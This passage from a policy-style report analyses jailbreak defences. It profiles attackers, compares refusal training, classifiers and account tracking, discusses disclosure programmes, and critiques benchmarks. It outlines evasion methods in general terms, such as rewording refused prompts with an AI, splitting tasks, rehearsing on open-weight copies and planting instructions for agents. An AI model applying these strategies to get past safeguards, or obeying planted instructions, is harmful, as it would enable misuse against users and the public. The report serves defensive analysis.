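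Anthropic disputes that the original finding was serious. It says that the technique was narrow and that several weaker models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If they could, the jailbreak gave an attacker little extra capability. Anthropic also argued at the time that recalling models over a single narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all releases across the industry. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so this is mostly one side's account.

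The dispute arose partly because the industry had no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how little effort it takes to use in an attack, and how easily others could find it. According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two.

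Retraining can also reduce false alarms. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the constitution for Fable 5's biology classifier, with advice from outside experts, and described the permitted uses in more detail. In August 2026, it reported that the retrained classifier sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. The classifier still blocks much of virology and toxicology, where the same question can help someone develop a vaccine or a weapon.

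### Reporting a jailbreak

A company can fix a jailbreak sooner if the person who finds it has a reason to report it. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with formal ways to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

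Google argues that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool for jailbreaks because they need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply with Peng and colleagues' argument that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Both could be right, since a company can block a known method quickly without fixing the underlying weakness.

The two companies that accept reports about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons require participants to sign non-disclosure agreements. Some secrecy is necessary, because publishing a working jailbreak before the company fixes it would let attackers use it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. But Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed, unless the company consents to disclosure. Such agreements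 also leave it unclear whether a researcher may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open. Anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after coordinating the date with Anthropic. But the programme doesn't pay, and someone with a valuable jailbreak could sell it to criminals instead.

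Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to receive reports, grade them and notify every affected company at once. The reports would stay secret for a limited time while the companies make repairs. The proposal is modelled on CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models into CERT/CC's process. Companies don't have to respond to these reports.

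## Which defences are adequate against which attacker

A developer has to decide which attackers to plan for before choosing defences, because a defence that stops one attacker may hardly slow another. The five profiles below cover most of the attackers that researchers have tested and companies have recorded.

| Attacker | Method | Access | Feedback | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | Pastes public jailbreaks without changing them | One ordinary account | Ignores refusals | $100, one day |
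| Amateur | Also has an AI model reword failed requests | Up to three accounts | Reads the text of refusals | $30,000, several weeks |
| Team | Also invents new methods and splits up tasks | 200 accounts, some of them stolen | Also works out which layer blocked a request | $500,000, six months |
| Rehearsing group | Also runs automated searches on models and classifiers similar to the target's | Also has white-box access to its own copies | Also gets unlimited feedback from those copies | $10 million, several years |
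| Planter | Puts instructions or false data in text that a victim's agent will read | No access to the victim's account | Learns only of successes, but can rehearse on a similar agent | $30,000, several weeks |

The amateur's $30,000 is the sum that Clymer and colleagues allow their novice. The other figures are illustrative.

Each of the four attackers from the copier to the rehearsing group can do everything that the weaker ones can, so a defence that is adequate against the rehearsing group is adequate against the other three. It may not be adequate against the planter, who wants to turn an agent against its user rather than get an answer from it. For example, a service could withstand the rehearsing group and still forward a customer's private email to a planter.

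An attacker can succeed more often just by repeating a request. 凤凰网科技's *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026) reports a test by Arena, a company that ranks AI models. Arena took 735 dangerous requests from real conversations and gave them, without a jailbreak, to 15 open-weight models acting as agents. The models complied in about 15% of runs. When Arena ran each request five times, an average of 28.8% succeeded at least once.

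The compliance rate of the most compliant model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, rose from 44.2% on one try to 68.3% over five. If every request had been equally easy, five independent tries would have brought it to about 95%. Some requests evidently succeed nearly every time and others almost never, so an attacker with a difficult request has to change it, which the amateur does but the copier does not.

### Five defences compared

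There is no agreed best combination of defences. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, does not recommend one because researchers are still working out how to measure resistance to new attacks. The ratings below are judgements based mostly on tests of single defences. "Strong" means the defence stops most attempts, "partial" means it makes an attack much harder, and "weak" means it does little.

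| Defence | Copier | Amateur | Team | Rehearsing group | Planter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Strong in the best models | Partial | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Input filter | Strong | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Exchange classifier | Strong | Strong | Partial | Weak | Weak |
| Account tracking | Weak | Strong | Partial | Weak | None |
| Limits on agent actions | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Strong |

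The ratings for exchange classifiers apply only to the subjects each classifier covers. A classifier trained on chemical weapons does not block fake invoices. The team can also split a task into questions that each look harmless, even when read with the answer.

Account tracking is weak against the copier, who pastes one prompt and leaves, giving the service little to track. The amateur fails many times on a few accounts, which is the behaviour tracking detects best. An exchange classifier and account tracking work well together against the amateur, because each request the classifier blocks is also a reason to examine the account.

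The rehearsing group avoids this by making its failed attempts on its own machines. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a podcast episode from September 2026, describes jailbreaks found on small open-weight models that transferred directly to leading commercial ones. The commercial service may then receive only a handful of requests, most of which work.

Limits on what an agent may do are weak against the first four attackers because users can take the forbidden step themselves. Someone who gets working malware from a model can run it on another computer. The limits matter more when the agent takes that step itself. In 29.5% of cases in Arena's test, the agent refused only after taking an action that a limit could have blocked.

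No defence in the table is strong against the rehearsing group. The Davies talk reports that the UK institute's team broke every system it tested, and the institute has less money than some governments could spend. A company worried about such a group can instead offer the most dangerous capabilities only to vetted users, or try to keep the model from learning them. The Frontier Model Forum calls the second option capability limitation, and says that developers increasingly do it for specialised biology models by filtering the training data. A jailbreak can't release knowledge that a model never had, although an attacker could paste some of it into the conversation. Both options also limit what honest scientists can do with the model.

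### When the better defence depends on the attacker

Suppose that a company can afford one of two defences. The first is a filter trained on public jailbreaks, which stops 95% of known prompts but only 10% of adapted ones. The second is a general classifier that stops 60% of both. The attack success rates are then:

| | Known prompts | Adapted prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | 5% | 90% |
| General classifier | 40% | 40% |

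The filter is eight times better against copiers. Against attackers who adapt, it lets through more than twice as many attacks as the classifier.

By the worst-case measure, the classifier wins as soon as the threat model includes a single attacker who adapts, since its highest success rate is 40% and the filter's is 90%. But if the company simply counts successful attacks, the answer depends on how many attackers adapt. If that share is s, the average success rate against the filter is

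0.05 × (1 − s) + 0.90 × s

The filter lets through 40% of attacks, the same as the classifier, when about 41% of attackers adapt. Below that share, the filter lets through fewer attacks than the classifier. For example, if 950 of 1,000 attackers are copiers and 50 adapt, about 93 attacks succeed against the filter and 400 against the classifier.

Counting successes treats a rude poem and a working pathogen as equally bad. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) instead calculates expected harm, using an attack tree, a diagram of the routes an attack could take. In simplified form,

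expected harm = the sum of Pr(ℓ) × H(ℓ) over all end points ℓ

where Pr(ℓ) is the probability of reaching an end point and H(ℓ) is the harm done there. In the next table, a copier's success causes 1 unit of harm and an adapter's causes between 1 and 100. The population is still 950 copiers and 50 adapters.

| Harm per adapter's success | Total harm with the filter | Total harm with the classifier |
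|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93 | 400 |
| 10 | 498 | 580 |
| 100 | 4,548 | 2,380 |

The filter is better in the top two rows, and the classifier is better in the last. In that row, the 5% of attackers who adapt cause 99% of the harm that gets past the filter, so the filter's excellent record against copiers hardly matters.

If an adapter's success causes h times as much harm as a copier's, the classifier is better when

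h > 0.7 × (1 − s) / s

The break-even point is about 13 if 5% of attackers adapt and about 69 if 1% do. The company may not know whether a skilled attacker is 200 or 2,000 times as dangerous, but in this example it doesn't need to, because both figures are well above either break-even point.

Worst-case harm is the same whether one attacker in three adapts or one in a million, so relying on it can lead a company to spend heavily on defending against an attacker who may not exist. Expected harm depends on numbers that companies know poorly, especially the share of attackers who are skilled, because skilled attackers are the hardest to find.

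The shares can also change overnight. If one adapter publishes a method that beats the filter, all 950 copiers can paste it. Until the company retrains the filter, 900 of every 1,000 attackers will succeed, compared with 400 against the classifier. The worst case is therefore a fair guide to what ordinary copiers will soon be able to do if a company is slow to fix its defences.

Attackers who are good at jailbreaking are often not the most dangerous, contrary to the assumption in the example. Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks separates expertise in cyberattacks from expertise in using language models, and the same distinction applies in biology. An experienced jailbreaker may not be able to culture bacteria, but becomes much more dangerous by selling a method to someone who can use the answers, such as a virologist who has never written a jailbreak.

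### Help from a less guarded model

The harm that a safeguard prevents also depends on what a blocked attacker does next. Suppose that a project succeeds 1% of the time without AI, 4% with the best downloadable model and 10% with a guarded commercial one. The commercial model's safeguards stop nine attackers in ten, and all of these switch to the downloadable model. The average success rate is then

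0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 10% = 4.6%

The safeguards cut the risk by 5.4 percentage points. If a new downloadable model has a success rate of 9%, up from 4% for the previous one, the same safeguards cut the risk by only 0.9 points, although they block just as many people.

This substitution argument holds when another model does the task about as well and the attacker can easily get it. Much ordinary fraud probably meets both conditions. In Arena's test, the open-weight models complied with 18.9% of requests for help with scams, compared with 11.6% for cyberattacks. Those figures understate what an attacker could get, because anyone who downloads a model can train away its refusals. Davies reports that open-weight models are 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

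Anthropic's rules for Claude Fable 5 take into account what other widely available models can do. The company wants to block Fable 5 from finding software vulnerabilities that those models can't find. It is more willing to allow Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities that other models can also find, on the grounds that this helps defenders more than attackers.

Its severity scale works similarly. One of Anthropic's examples is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak today would get the lowest rating, because every scanner detects the flaw.

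The argument fails when the guarded model can do something that the alternatives can't. Some projects need every step to be right, so a slightly weaker model may be useless for them. Zhu and colleagues found that a jailbreak doesn't necessarily remove the stronger model's advantage, so an attacker may get much more from jailbreaking the guarded model than from using a weaker one without restrictions.

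Open-weight models can even make safeguards on the stronger model more important, because attackers can use them to attack that model rather than to replace it. The amateur uses one to reword refused requests, the team uses one to split up a task, and the rehearsing group practises its attacks on one.

Companies' own risk thresholds also depend on what else an attacker could use. According to an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, most biosafety thresholds are based on whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise "compared to other available resources". As downloadable models improve, a guarded model adds less to what is already available, so it could fall below the threshold without becoming any safer.

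The argument also causes a problem when every company uses it at once. Suppose two companies have equally capable, unguarded models that each raise the project's success rate to 10%. If one company adds perfect safeguards, attackers move to the other and the rate stays at 10%. If both add them, it falls to 4%. Each company can truthfully say that its safeguards would achieve nothing on their own, even though the two sets together would prevent more than half of the successes. This is a good reason for a shared minimum standard, though such a standard can do little about a model that people have already downloaded, because its developer can't take it back.

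### Claims that name their attacker

A safeguard claim that names its attacker, with invented numbers, could read:

"Over six weeks, fewer than 2% of attackers with three accounts, an AI assistant and $30,000 will get detailed answers to most of our dangerous biology questions. The service refuses 0.1% of harmless biology requests. We haven't tested the service against attackers with stolen accounts or against text planted by third parties."

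Outsiders could disprove this claim by hiring people who match the description. A customer who runs an email agent can also tell from the claim that they need to look for other evidence.

Companies already specify types of attacker when they describe how dangerous a model is. According to *BioTIER* (2026), Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4.8 because the model could plausibly help people with basic technical backgrounds pursue known biological weapons. Anthropic judged that the model did not reach its higher threshold, CB-2, which concerns experts and novel weapons. If a biology undergraduate got past the safeguards, that would show they were inadequate for their stated purpose, but a trained virologist getting past them would not by itself show this.

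A claim that names the attacker can still be too vague to be useful. The CB-2 threshold is fairly precise about whom it covers, giving "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" as an example, but its test is whether a model would "significantly help" them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes an admission that Claude Opus 4.7 and many other models already give significant help if the phrase is taken at face value. The threshold therefore needs a number, such as how much faster the team works with the model or how much more often it succeeds.

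A claim should also specify which service it covers. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, recommends a separate judgement for each major way of offering a model. A company may use different safeguards for different customers and platforms, and the team will look for the weakest.

### Four proposed yardsticks

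Besides GovAI's proposal, developers can use three other ways to assess safeguards or the attacks that get past them. FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard with its leaderboard in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's guidance is *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that in November the Frontier Model Forum proposed ratings for individual jailbreaks.

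| Yardstick | What it judges | Attacker assumed | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI's proposal | Each deployment of a model, for biology | Several, matched to "safeguard levels" | Other kinds of misuse; finished tests of access controls and monitoring |
| Forum's severity ratings | One jailbreak | Someone who has that jailbreak | Jailbreaks that nobody has reported |
| FAR.AI's Minimal Standard | A chat service | Someone who combines public techniques but doesn't react to refusals | Adaptive attacks, agents and account tracking |
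| AI Security Institute's guidance | A developer's evidence for its safeguards | Whoever the developer names | A minimum that applies to every developer |

All four concern people who misuse a model themselves, so a company could do well on every one and still run an agent that follows instructions an attacker has planted in its inputs.

**GovAI's proposal** comes closest to judging the same safeguards against different attackers. It would combine test results for the whole set of safeguards into levels that indicate which threat actors a deployment can withstand. Companies would have to report false alarms on harmless prompts as well as successful attacks, and the requirements would tighten as models gave more help with biology. But the framework is preliminary, and GovAI acknowledges that today's tests concentrate on the model and don't cover access controls or monitoring after release.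 Those defences matter most against the amateur and the team, so a level based only on today's tests would not reliably show whether a deployment can withstand either attacker.

**FAR.AI's standard** assumes an attacker between the copier and the amateur, because its attacks are static. Timm and colleagues say that a model that fails lacks state-of-the-art security, but that one that passes may still be insecure. The summary of *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the standard as a minimum built from defences that other developers already use, so a company has little basis for objecting that it is impossible to meet.

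The researchers ran most models at high reasoning settings, which they say generally make models harder to jailbreak. This makes the test easier to pass than it should be, because an attacker can choose a lower setting if the service offers one. A pass at the high setting therefore doesn't show that a model would resist even an attacker who only copies existing jailbreaks, if that attacker uses a lower setting.

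**The Forum's severity ratings** resemble the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws. According to Ferreira, the ratings depend on the capability a jailbreak adds, its scope and how easy it is to deploy. Anthropic's July draft, which uses similar criteria, adds up scores on four axes to place a jailbreak on a scale from 0 to 4. Each step is several times as serious as the one below. If the jailbreak gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools, the rating is 0 and the scoring stops. Otherwise, reviewers may raise the calculated rating but not lower it.

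Anthropic's scale tends to rate an attack lower if only the rehearsing group could find it, because a jailbreak that takes months of specialist work scores zero for discoverability. This is reasonable for deciding which of many reported jailbreaks to fix first, since copiers can't use a method they can't get. It is less suitable for judging safety against a government that can spend those months. Reviewers can raise a rating, but this helps only if they think of that attacker.

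Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that labs contest the severity of reported jailbreaks and decide for themselves when to update their safeguards. A shared rating scale would settle some arguments between companies and the people who report jailbreaks, because both sides would answer the same questions.

**The Security Institute's guidance** sets out five principles that form a step-by-step plan. It is the most flexible of the four because developers name their own threat actors and assumptions. This flexibility is also its weakness, since one company can prepare for the copier and another for the team while both follow the guidance. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents Clymer and colleagues' safety case as an example of how to connect test results to a decision. The novice attacker in that safety case is a sensible starting point for other developers,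 but the conclusion doesn't extend to an attacker with 200 accounts.

### Benchmarks with fixed attacks

Customers are more likely to see a public ranking than a safety case. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the company's Safety Index on 1 December. The index combines five tests of whether models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. At least two use prompts designed to get around refusals. One is the company's own set of common adversarial techniques, and the other is a version of *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), a test built from 500 adversarial prompts written by experts.

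These prompts don't change in response to the model, so the index mainly measures resistance to the copier. A high score gives little information about resistance to the amateur, who keeps trying after the first prompt fails. Artificial Analysis calls the index a starting point and plans to add more sophisticated techniques.

Models with the same score can also differ in how often they refuse harmful and harmless requests. The index gives more weight to refusing harmful requests than to answering harmless ones. Suppose, for illustration, that refusals count twice as much as answers in a weighted average. A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 90% of harmless ones scores 90. So does a model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers only 72% of harmless ones. The second model answers a tenth as many harmful requests but refuses almost three times as many harmless ones.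 A bank and a medical research laboratory would probably choose different models.

Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' own services, and open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. Leaving out the classifiers is realistic, because an attacker who downloads a model won't install one. But the attacker can also remove the refusal training that the index measures. For open-weight models, the score therefore applies only to attackers who leave the model unchanged, and even the amateur could modify it.

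MLCommons, an industry consortium, has a public test that measures how much a system's safety score drops when testers apply a set of attack techniques. A small drop doesn't always mean the system is safe, because a system that was already unsafe has less room to get worse. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* takes its attacks from public competitions and keeps its test items private. Developers therefore can't train a model on the exact questions, which makes a good score more meaningful.

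Gray Swan reports that a single jailbreak attempt for chemical weapons has a 1.4% chance of working on GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance on Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, 50 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra would have about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once. Arena's results suggest that repetition alone succeeds less often than this, while an attacker who learns from each failure might succeed more often. A benchmark could measure the amateur's chances directly by having an AI agent reword each failed prompt up to 50 times and publishing the success rate after each attempt.
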